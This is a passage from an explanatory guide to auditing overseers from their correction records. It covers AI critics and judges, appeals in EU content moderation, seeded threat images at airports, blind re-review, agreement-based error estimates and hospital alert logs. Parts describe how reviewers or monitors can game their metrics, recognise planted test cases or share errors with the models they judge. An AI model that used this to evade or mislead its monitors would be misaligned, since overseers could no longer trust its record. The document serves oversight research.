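An auditor who sees only the edited images would count the 23 spoiled ones as successes for the critic and the 226 repaired ones as false alarms. This makes the critic look worse than it was, because its edits repaired far more images than they spoiled, whereas a critic whose edits mostly caused damage would look better than it was. An auditor can avoid both errors by judging the output as it stood before the correction, if someone has kept a copy.

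### When corrections do little harm because the model ignores them

A reviewer that spoils few correct answers isn't necessarily accurate, because the solver may ignore its false alarms. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and then reviewed its own solutions. It got 52 right at first, but wrongly rejected 18 of those on review. It changed only three of the 18, all to wrong answers, and repeated the other 15 despite its own criticism.

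Self-review also repaired nine wrong answers, bringing the number of right answers to 58, but this gain could be due to chance. If the model had acted on all 18 false alarms and got every one wrong, the total would have been 43. A reviewer from a different model family, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly rejected only one right answer and raised the total to 64. Self-review spoiled three right answers and gpt-oss-20b spoiled none, but comparing them by this damage alone would badly understate the difference between them.

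Training a model to resist criticism in order to stop cascades may also make it ignore justified criticism. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that teaching a model not to yield to empty objections can make it worse at revising a wrong answer when someone supplies real evidence. In the formula, such training may reduce both g and h. If it halves both, the reviewer's false alarms do half as much harm and its correct flags do half as much good, so the break-even precision stays the same.

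Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, found that even an accurate correction can make a model's prediction worse if other errors remain. They studied models that read breast ultrasound scans. These models first describe features of a lump, such as its margin, and then use the description to predict whether the lump is malignant. A radiologist can correct a feature before the model makes its prediction. All the corrections in this study were accurate.

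Lai and colleagues compared a model trained for good average performance after corrections with one trained to withstand the worst case. From the same starting predictions, the worst-case model was less responsive to corrections in general, so corrections did less harm but also less good. The lost benefit outweighed the avoided harm in all 21 comparisons.

Corrections can also appear less harmful because the model was worse to begin with, leaving them less to spoil. Lai and colleagues tested a training penalty for harmful corrections on models that identify birds in photographs. The penalty reduced the measured harm in all 80 versions of the test, but the predictions after correction were also worse in all 80, almost entirely because they had been worse before correction. In the ultrasound study, a hospital that chose whichever of the two training methods showed less harm from corrections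 would have picked the less helpful model on all three collections of scans.

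## What reversals on appeal show in content moderation

When a platform removes a post, the user can appeal, and the second decision is a check on the first. In the EU, users have had this right on all large platforms since the Digital Services Act came fully into force in February 2024. A dispute can go through three stages:

1. The platform removes a post, suspends an account, or leaves up a post that someone has reported.
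2. The user complains to the platform, which reviews its own decision.
3. If the user is still dissatisfied, an independent out-of-court body can review the decision.

An out-of-court dispute settlement body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to the Czech regulator CTU's guide, *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. Its decision isn't binding, and the user can go to court at any time. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven such bodies. All are free for users, and the platform pays the costs whoever wins.

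In this process the platform is the overseer, so a mistaken removal is a false alarm and a violating post left up is a miss. The European Commission reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms and conditions rather than removing content reported as illegal. Out-of-court reviewers may therefore find that a platform applied its rule correctly even if the rule is bad.

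### Reversals and missing evidence

Disputes that reached an outside body had a higher reversal rate than the 30% for platforms' internal appeals. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers decisions by one such body, based in Dublin, between April 2025 and March 2026. Its reviewers ask whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions that protect human rights. Where they could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time:

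| What the platform did | Cases reviewed | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

But in most disputes the reviewers never saw the content. If a platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. It issued 7,378 default decisions. In the disputes it reviewed, it reversed the platform's decision 1,714 times and agreed with it 1,193 times. Counting the default decisions as reversals would raise the reversal rate from 59% to 88%.

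The distortion is greatest for suspended accounts. Subtracting the default decisions about individual posts from the total number of default decisions leaves roughly 5,000 about accounts. Including these would raise the reversal rate for accounts from 35% to about 98%. Account suspensions would then appear to be the worst decisions, even though they held up best under review.

A default decision shows only that the platform didn't provide evidence. The centre's reviewers would have reversed 17% of all the decisions if platforms were right in every default case and 88% if they were wrong in every one, and the true figure could be anywhere in between. The 59% rate may not hold for the default cases, because platforms may be more willing or able to send content in some kinds of case than in others.

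News reports can combine the two kinds of decision in one figure. When the centre published its first report, Tech Policy Press (2025) wrote that over three-quarters of platforms' decisions had been overturned. The article explained that the figure included cases in which the platform hadn't provided the content, but a reader who remembered only the figure would overestimate how often reviewers found a mistake.

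According to Appeals Centre Europe, platforms sometimes say they can't locate the content even when the user has supplied the agreed details. The problem continued in the year to September 2026, when the centre asked Google for more than 850 items and received two, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

Even a full review of a suspended account covers only part of the case, because the centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. If that post did break them, the suspension may still have depended on earlier strikes that were false alarms.

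### What appeals leave unknown

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 10,000 of the removals (1%), and the platform reverses 3,000 of those (30%). If every appeal was decided correctly, the platform made at least 3,000 mistakes, or 0.3% of all removals. Nobody has checked the other 990,000 removals. If all of them were mistakes too, the error rate would be 99.3%.

Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires knowing who appeals. Someone who thinks a removal was a mistake has more reason to appeal than someone who knowingly broke the rules. If mistaken removals are r times as likely to lead to an appeal as correct ones, the share of removals that were mistakes is

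3 ÷ (3 + 7r)

because the appeals contain three mistaken removals for every seven correct ones. The same 30% reversal rate could therefore mean any of the following:

| Chance of appeal after a mistaken removal, compared with a correct one | Share of all removals that were mistakes |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 46% |
| The same | 30% |
| Five times as high | 8% |
| Ten times as high | 4% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only if users are equally likely to appeal correct and mistaken removals. It is less plausible that they appeal correct removals more often, but this could happen if spammers routinely appealed every removal while ordinary users didn't bother to appeal mistaken ones.

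Counting appeals doesn't solve this problem. If a platform made its appeal button easier to find, it might receive twice as many appeals and reverse twice as many decisions without making any more mistakes. The known error rate would double to 0.6% only because people had reported more of the errors.

### Which disputes go to a second judge

Legal scholars have long faced the same difficulty with court cases. Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that disputes that reach trial are not a representative sample of all disputes, because the parties settle many of them first.

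In their model, a dispute's position on a line shows how far the defendant's behaviour departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff wins if the behaviour is on the wrong side of the standard. Each party knows where the standard is, but has only a rough idea of where the dispute lies. They go to trial if

plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning − defendant's estimate of the same chance > cost saved by settling ÷ amount at stake

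*The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, by Klerman and Lee, shows why this favours close cases. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the dispute lies exactly on the legal standard, and the defendant places it one standard deviation further towards the defendant's side. The plaintiff then estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and the defendant estimates it at 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If both place the dispute much further towards the defendant's side, still one standard deviation apart, their estimates might be 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of about 2 points. If settling would save costs equal to a tenth of the amount at stake, the first pair would go to trial and the second would settle.

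Priest and Klein's more famous prediction is that the share of trials plaintiffs win approaches 50% as both parties become better at judging their case, because only disputes very close to the standard then reach trial. This happens whether plaintiffs would have won 10% or 90% of all disputes, provided that both sides have the same amount at stake.

Klerman and Lee report that a large body of later research confirms the selection argument, that tried cases are not a random sample, but that support for the 50% prediction is modest. They also reject Priest and Klein's view that nothing can be inferred from trial win rates about the legal standard or the quality of cases. Win rates can be informative, but only if the reader accounts for how cases were selected for trial.

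The appeals centre's figures for removed content are weak evidence for the 50% prediction. The reversal rates were close to 50% for Facebook (55%), TikTok (49%) and Instagram (47%), but they varied much more between policy areas. The disputes also differ from lawsuits because users pay nothing and face no costs if they lose, so they have little reason to drop a weak case.

A fee could change that. Sullivan and colleagues, who work with a group of online platforms on dispute settlement, describe a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec in which people paid a fee to complain about a moderation decision. If the platform lost, it had to reimburse the fee and pay the dispute body. The platform's decisions became more accurate. The first draft of the Digital Services Act included a similar arrangement, but the final law made user fees optional, and competition between dispute bodies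 has driven them to zero.

Reintroducing the fee might improve platforms' decisions, as it did in the experiment. It would probably also discourage people with weak cases from appealing, which would raise the reversal rate even if the platforms' decisions stayed the same. Someone who compared the rates before and after might then conclude that the decisions had become worse when they had improved.

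Platforms also influence which disputes go further. Suppose two platforms make identical decisions and each receives 1,000 internal complaints. In each case, 300 are about obvious mistakes, 100 about borderline mistakes, 100 about borderline decisions that were right, and 500 about decisions that were obviously right. Platform A corrects the obvious mistakes and rejects the other complaints, while Platform B rejects them all. If users give up only when the platform was obviously right, the results are:

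| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reversal rate | 30% | 0% |
| Disputes sent to the outside body | 200 | 500 |
| Outside reversal rate | 50% | 80% |

Platform A looks worse if only internal reversals are counted, even though it is the platform that corrected its mistakes. The 30% internal reversal rate in the EU may likewise reflect poor first decisions, careful reviews, or both. If a regulator penalised platforms for internal reversals, they would have a reason to reject valid complaints.

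### Mistakes in both directions

The appeals centre found many mistaken removals and many violations that platforms had left up. Facebook, for example, lost 187 disputes about removed content and 329 about content it had left up. If Facebook's only problem were an overly strict threshold, it would probably have left up few violations.

But these figures don't prove that Facebook's moderators are unusually bad at telling violations from acceptable posts, since any imperfect moderator will remove some acceptable posts and leave up some violations. The test used on radiologists can't settle the question, because appeals don't reveal the total number of either mistake.

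The reversal rates for separate policies are more suggestive:

| Policy | Removals reversed | Decisions to leave content up reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |
| Fraud and scams | 19 of 33 (58%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Misinformation | 0 of 12 (0%) | 96 of 310 (31%) |

On these figures, platforms seem too strict about restricted goods and too lenient about hate speech. They also seem to have trouble telling scams from legitimate posts, since their decisions on scams were often reversed both when they removed posts and when they left them up. Platforms did best on misinformation, though only 12 of those cases concerned removals.

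The reversal rate could be higher for posts left up than for removals even if the platforms' threshold was well placed, because of who brings the disputes. Three civil society organisations that monitor hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up. These organisations know the rules and have reason to choose posts that break them. Someone whose own post was removed as hate speech may appeal out of conviction, even if the rule is clear.

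These disputes can still reveal specific problems. Reviewers sided with digiQ, a Slovak organisation, in 84% of its disputes. Most involved hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that the platforms hadn't assessed at all. Platforms could check whether their filters work poorly in Slovak without knowing what share of all Slovak posts they get wrong. One successful appeal over a wrongly banned image can also help a platform find every copy it removed.

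Selection also makes changes over time hard to interpret. In the year to September 2026, the centre's reversal rate rose to 74%, while scams became the largest policy area among new eligible disputes. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that reviewers could see the content in nearly 5,000 cases. The reversal rate was 86% in the more than 1,000 disputes about possible scams left online.

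Scams explain only part of the rise. Without the roughly 1,000 scam cases, 86% of which were reversed, the reversal rate for the remaining 4,000 or so is still about 71%, well above the earlier 59%. Platforms may have become less accurate, or other parts of the caseload may have changed. For example, one organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts after a Champions League football match, and Meta lost all of the first 20 that the centre reviewed.

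The procedure also changed, and users can now let a platform reverse its decision when the centre first contacts it. If platforms use this to correct obvious mistakes, fewer of those mistakes will reach the reviewers, which should lower the reversal rate. The rate rose anyway, but the increase from the previous year doesn't show how much the platforms' accuracy changed.

### Meta's estimates of its own mistakes

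A platform can estimate its error rate without waiting for appeals. In January 2025, when Meta announced changes to allow more speech on its platforms, it said that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. It later reported in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* that it had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%.

Fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean greater accuracy. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the number of mistaken removals depends on the number of removals and their precision. If a platform cut its removals by 75% with the same precision, its mistaken removals would also fall by 75%, but it would probably miss more violations.

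Meta has since published its precision, the share of removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, the averages were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, so about one removal in 11 or 12 was a mistake.

Meta also expresses its mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content posted. This figure is much smaller than the share of removals that were mistaken because the vast majority of posts are never removed. It's useful for estimating how often an ordinary post disappears by mistake, but of little use for judging whether a particular removal was right. The number of mistakes can still be large. If users posted 200 billion items in a quarter, 0.1% would be 200 million.

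To estimate precision, Meta samples content it has acted against and has people label each item again. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says two people may review an item, with a third to settle disagreements. Because Meta draws the sample from its own actions, the estimate doesn't depend on which users choose to appeal.

The estimate helps explain how a high reversal rate can coexist with a much lower error rate. Suppose 9% of the million removals in the earlier example were mistakes, a rate similar to Facebook's. Appeals would then have corrected 3,000 of 90,000 mistakes, or one in 30. Mistaken removals would need to be only about four times as likely as correct ones to be appealed to produce a 30% reversal rate.

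An average precision of 91% can also hide poor performance in a small policy area. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of Facebook posts for spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If a platform removed 300 million posts for spam with 92% precision and 5 million for incitement with 60% precision, its overall precision would still be 91.5%. Meta measures the areas separately when it estimates its total number of mistakes, but its headline figures don't show the differences.

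The people who relabel the samples follow Meta's policies and can make mistakes. Changes in how they work can also look like changes on the platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that adult nudity on Instagram "appeared to increase" because changes to reviewer training and procedures affected how reviewers labelled the samples. The same report describes a real moderation failure, in which a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of mistaken removals.

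Precision covers only what a platform removed. Meta separately estimates prevalence, the percentage of content views that are views of violating content. For adult nudity on Facebook, it was between 0.07% and 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Prevalence depends on how much violating content people post, how widely it spreads, and how much of it moderators miss. A platform could therefore have low prevalence and still reject many valid reports from users.

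A random sample of all moderation decisions, including decisions to leave reported posts up, would show how often posts are wrongly removed and how often they are wrongly left up. If independent reviewers examined 1,000 randomly chosen removals and found 90 mistakes, the error rate for removals would probably be between 7% and 11%. With the 10,000 appeals in the earlier example, it could be anywhere between 0.3% and 99.3%. But the platform would have to hand over every item in the sample. If it withheld 300 of the 1,000 removals and reviewers found 63 mistakes among the other 700, the error rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 6% to 36%.

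## How to audit an overseer from its record of corrections

A log of corrections doesn't show whether an overseer is reliable, but it does show which outputs to re-examine. An audit can combine several checks, which answer different questions:

| Check | What it needs | What it yields | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed replay | Saved outputs and a working copy of the old overseer | How much of a change in the flag rate came from the overseer | Both overseers may make the same mistake |
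| Seeded cases | Realistic items with known answers | Sensitivity, and also specificity if some items are sound | Overseers may recognise the items |
| Blind re-review | Random samples of flags and passes, and trusted reviewers | Sensitivity, specificity and fault rate on real work | Misses are rare, so the sample contains few |
| Comparing several overseers | Their verdicts on the same outputs | Error rates without a trusted answer | Shared mistakes look like accuracy |
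| Reading the log | Dates and written reasons | Where to look first | An overseer that fails to flag leaves no entry |

### Replay old and new outputs past both overseers

If the flag rate rises after a company has changed both its model and its overseer, a crossed replay can separate the two causes. The auditor gives both versions of the model the same requests, then has both versions of the overseer judge all the answers. Suppose the flag rates are:

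| | Old model's outputs | New model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old overseer | 2% | 4% |
| New overseer | 7% | 10% |

The company's flag rate rose eight percentage points, from 2% to 10%. Changing only the overseer adds five points on the old model's outputs and six on the new model's. Changing only the model adds two or three points, depending on the overseer, so most of the rise came from the overseer.

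Both overseers judged the same outputs, so people need to read only those on which the verdicts differ. Suppose the new overseer flags 650 of the new model's outputs that the old one passed. Checking a random 50 of these would show whether most of the 650 have faults that the old overseer missed.

The replay requires a copy of the old overseer and everything the overseer saw when it made its decision. If a provider has replaced the language model behind the old overseer, the auditor may have only the old overseer's recorded verdicts on the old outputs. The other three figures in the table still give one estimate of each effect, five points for the overseer and three for the model. With human reviewers, the auditor can mix old outputs into their current work to see whether they have become stricter. Agents are harder to replay because a stricter monitor might have blocked an early action,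 and the agent would then have done something else.

A replay can also attribute a change to the model when the model hasn't become worse. In the biology test described earlier, a judge wrongly ranked Gemma 3 12B behind Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler also gave both models' answers to a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, which made the same mistake and put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points, even though both are Gemma models. Two overseers can therefore agree on the wrong conclusion, so someone still has to check a sample of outputs.

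### Plant cases with known answers

Airports have used seeded cases for many years. Software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. When the security screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who detect too few of the artificial threats.

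Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport using artificial threats. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose detection rate for artificial threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the artificial ones. The artificial threats were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstated how many real threats a screener would catch.

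Judging an individual takes many cases. With about 100 images per screener, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for comparing groups. For decisions that affect one person, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. The airport added images to 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to examine about 7,400 bags to see that many. At the same rate, a developer who reviews 50 commands a day would need nearly 150 working days. With one seeded case per person, as in Anthropic's planted-command experiment, an auditor can measure the performance of a group of reviewers but not of the individuals in it.

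Overseers may also learn to recognise the seeds. The average detection rate at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of these images, of which 24% showed visible artefacts and 26% unrealistic scenarios. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. An AI monitor might similarly respond to the style of an artificial case rather than the danger in it.

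The airport's records had a more basic gap, because they couldn't show each screener's false alarms. The software recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, often for ordinary reasons such as a large bottle of liquid. A screener who reported every bag would have had a perfect detection rate. An auditor can close this gap by also seeding sound cases, such as harmless commands that look alarming.

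Seeded faults also inflate the flag rate. If 3% of an overseer's cases are seeded faults and it catches 80% of them, they add 2.4 percentage points, which the auditor has to remove before calculating the rate for real work.

### Re-review flags and passes without showing the verdicts

Blind re-review tests the overseer without artificial cases. The auditor takes one random sample of outputs the overseer flagged and another of outputs it passed, shuffles them together, and gives them to more trusted reviewers without the overseer's verdicts. Hiding the verdicts stops the reviewers from deferring to them. Shuffling helps because, as Buser and colleagues note, people are more likely to overlook things they rarely encounter. Reviewers who read only passed outputs might go through hundreds without seeing a fault.

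Suppose an overseer has judged 10,000 outputs and flagged 1,000. The reviewers re-check 200 of the flags and uphold 60. They also re-check 400 of the 9,000 passes and find that 2 are faulty. Scaling each sample up to the size of its group gives:

| | Really faulty | Really sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer flagged it | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Overseer let it through | 45 | 8,955 | 9,000 |
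| Total | 345 | 9,655 | 10,000 |

The overseer's sensitivity is 300 ÷ 345, or about 87%, and its specificity is 8,955 ÷ 9,655, or about 93%. The model's fault rate is about 3.5%, roughly a third of the flag rate.

The 600 re-checked outputs include 60 right flags, 140 false alarms, 2 misses and 398 right passes. Without scaling, these counts give a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 74%. Both figures are badly wrong because flags make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of all outputs.

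The specificity estimate is fairly precise, with a range of about 92% to 93.5% after allowing for chance in the sample of flags. The sensitivity estimate is less precise because it depends on only two faulty passes. If the reviewers had found one, it would have been 93%, and if they had found three, 82%. Finding 2 in 400 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.06% to 1.8%, or between 5 and 160 misses among the 9,000 passes, so the sensitivity could be as low as 65% or as high as 98%. If the reviewers checked 4,000 passes and found 20 faulty, the range would narrow to between 81% and 92%.

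An auditor can re-check fewer outputs if the overseer records how suspicious it was of each one. Suppose 36 of the 45 misses are among the 1,000 passes that looked most suspicious. If the auditor takes 160 of the 400 re-checks from that group and weights each result by the number of outputs it represents, the estimate would be about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 800. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used weights of this kind in an audit of AI systems that make clinical decisions.

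Many audits don't re-check the passes. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited to Positive Results* that medical researchers usually give the confirming test only to people who have already tested positive. In the example, re-checking only the flags would show that 30% of them were right, but not whether the overseer had missed 5 faults or 5,000.

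Upholding a flag also doesn't show that the correction helped. Chen and colleagues took 150 cases in which an AI system had made its first clinical error and tried two kinds of correction. The system resolved 24.8% of the errors when it was only told to reconsider, and 73.6% when the correction explained the problem and the right action. But new and potentially unsafe decisions followed the explained corrections more often (30.2% against 19.7%). All the corrections responded to real errors, so an auditor who counted only upheld flags would have missed the difference between the two kinds.

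### Estimate error rates from agreement

When a trusted answer is unavailable or costs too much, an auditor can estimate how accurate each overseer is from the patterns of agreement among several overseers who judged the same outputs.

Imagine three AI judges, A, B and C, that make their mistakes independently. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each is as accurate on faulty outputs as on sound ones. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, then

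agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of outputs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2a − 1. So 2a − 1 is 0.8, and A's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C, though nobody knew the right answer to a single case. (The square root could also be −0.8, which would make A right only 10% of the time, so the method has to assume that the judges do better than chance.)

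*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a more general method, developed for medical records, that allows each observer a separate error rate for each kind of answer. The calculation can start from the majority answer in each case. It then estimates each observer's error rates against those answers, recalculates the likely answers with more weight on the better observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

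Two overseers are enough for an auditor to estimate their error rates if both judge two groups of outputs with different fault rates. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) assume that the overseers err independently and that each has the same error rates in both groups. For each group, the auditor counts the outputs flagged by both overseers, by only the first, by only the second and by neither. These four counts add up to the group's size, so only three are independent. The two groups therefore provide six independent counts, as many as there are unknowns: each overseer's sensitivity and specificity, and each group's fault rate.

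Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. A separate study of 362 patients with laboratory-proven tuberculosis had found similar miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

A company could try the same method on two kinds of task, one of which produces more faults. But faults in harder tasks may also be harder to spot, in which case the overseers' error rates would differ between the groups. The method can also require far more data than a re-review. According to simulations in *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a study of tuberculosis tests for cattle, estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within about five points would take about 50,000 animals.

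### When overseers share mistakes

Agreement is misleading if overseers make the same mistakes. Suppose all three judges are right 80% of the time, but A and B are the same model under different names. They agree with each other on every output, and each agrees with C on 68%. The formula then gives A and B an accuracy of 100% and C, the only independent judge, an accuracy of 68%.

Real AI judges are not exact copies, but their errors overlap a great deal. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly judges' errors were correlated when they chose the better of two answers. A panel of n judges with an average error correlation of r contains about as much information as

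n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. For their main panel of ten, built from five small open models, r was 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but r was 0.56, and the three were worth only 1.4 judges. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since frontier judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same one.

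*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found similar overlap in errors among nine somewhat older models that judged whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all miss fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and similar ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through shared errors. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But the overlap was about as large in a separate test that involved choosing the better answer.

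Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised models for scoring work and found that the two kinds tended to make the same errors.

An overseer can make the same mistakes as the model it watches. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. A company that switches to an overseer from the same family as its model might see fewer flags and wrongly conclude that the model has improved.

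Estimates from agreement are still somewhat useful. Simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* show that wrongly assuming independent errors biases the results, but much less than treating one imperfect test as the truth. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to measure both the judges' accuracy and their shared errors. In the example with two copies, a few dozen trusted answers would be enough to show that A and B aren't perfect.

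Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five small open ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9. But its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

### Look for clues already in the log

A sudden change in the log can reveal a problem that a high but steady rate would not. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a review of about 1,500 kinds of alert at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Eleven kinds accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these showed a steady trend, while three had risen sharply. Staff overrode about 95% of alerts in both groups, so the override rate alone would not have distinguished them.

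One of the three alerts warned that an infected patient was not under the right isolation precautions. It surged in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. Interviews showed that the alert, originally meant for infection-control administrators, now also interrupted bedside nurses, who considered it outside their job. The review recommended sending it only to the administrators. A sudden rise can therefore come from a change in the surroundings, even if the overseer and the people it watches have not changed.

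Written comments can help explain why people reject an overseer's decisions. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) studied the reasons that clinicians at a Boston hospital group typed when they overrode alerts. For the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments, the researchers checked samples of the comments against patients' records. They found that 62 rules were broken, meaning that the alert had appeared at least once when it shouldn't have under the rule's own logic, and that another 13 needed improvement.

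One rule warned about low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin. A clinician complained that the alert was inappropriate because the patient's level was 4.3, well above the limit of 3.0. The laboratory sometimes entered a word such as "hemolyzed" where the software expected a number, and this set off the alert. After the hospital group fixed the rule, these alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker to patients who were already taking one, because the software classified their drug, carvedilol, under a different heading.

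Aaron and colleagues then tested ways of finding faulty rules without reading every comment. When they ranked the rules by how often clinicians commented on them, only 8 of the top 20 had a malfunction, fewer than the roughly 12 expected from a random order. When they ranked them by the share of comments that contained annoyed words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 did. The content of the comments was therefore a much better guide to faulty rules than their number. The hospital group now sends all the previous day's comments to the staff who maintain the alerts, with the annoyed ones highlighted.

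This kind of audit works only if people record useful reasons for their corrections. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes two Saudi hospitals where staff typed a reason for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as a single repeated letter. The reason staff chose most often from the menu was "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the physician approved it.

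Nobody can comment on an alert that never appears. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that malfunctions often last a long time and that missing alerts are particularly hard to detect. An auditor can find these failures by planting faults and re-reviewing cases the overseer passed, because neither method depends on someone noticing a flag.

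### Set a rule for switching off bad checks

Once people can rate an overseer's flags, a company can switch off the checks whose flags they rate worst. Google has done this with the automated checks that comment on its programmers' code. Programmers can mark a comment as not useful, and Google disables any check whose comments they mark too often.

A limit on a check's rejection rate is reliable only with enough ratings. Suppose the limit is 10% and programmers reject 3 of a check's first 20 comments, or 15%. A check with a long-run rejection rate of 8% would do at least this badly about one time in five. If programmers reject 30 of 200 comments, which is also 15%, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

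The ratings also have to reflect whether the flags are right. Programmers can often tell quickly whether a comment on their code is correct, but doctors in the outpatient study described earlier were usually wrong to override kidney alerts. A hospital that switched off the alerts doctors overrode most often would have lost warnings they needed. It would be safer to re-review a sample of a check's flags before disabling it. It would also be safer to keep running the check with its results hidden, so that someone can see what it would have caught.

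### Make the statistics hard to game

Reviewers who know how their manager will judge them may change what they flag. A team with the record in the re-review example has 300 correct flags, 700 false alarms and 45 misses. If the manager rewards a low correction rate, the team could flag only the 100 most obvious cases, of which perhaps 90 are faulty. False alarms would fall from 700 to 10 and precision would rise from 30% to 90%, but misses would rise from 45 to 255. Someone who looked only at the corrections would not see the additional misses.

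Other measures invite different tricks:

| What the manager rewards | Easy way to score well | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Few corrections, or high precision | Flag only obvious faults | Seeded faults and re-reviewed passes |
| Many seeded faults caught | Flag almost everything, or learn to recognise the seeds | Seeded sound cases and new seeds |
| Few reversals on appeal | Reject valid appeals | Review by an outside body |

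Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to how many artificial threats they detect. If nobody measures each screener's false alarms, screeners have a reason to report more bags, though the study doesn't show that they do.

An auditor can make gaming harder by judging overseers on both misses and false alarms, weighted by the harm each does. The auditor can also choose cases for re-review only after the overseer has decided them, so that the overseer cannot take extra care over those cases.

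### Check the reference judgement too

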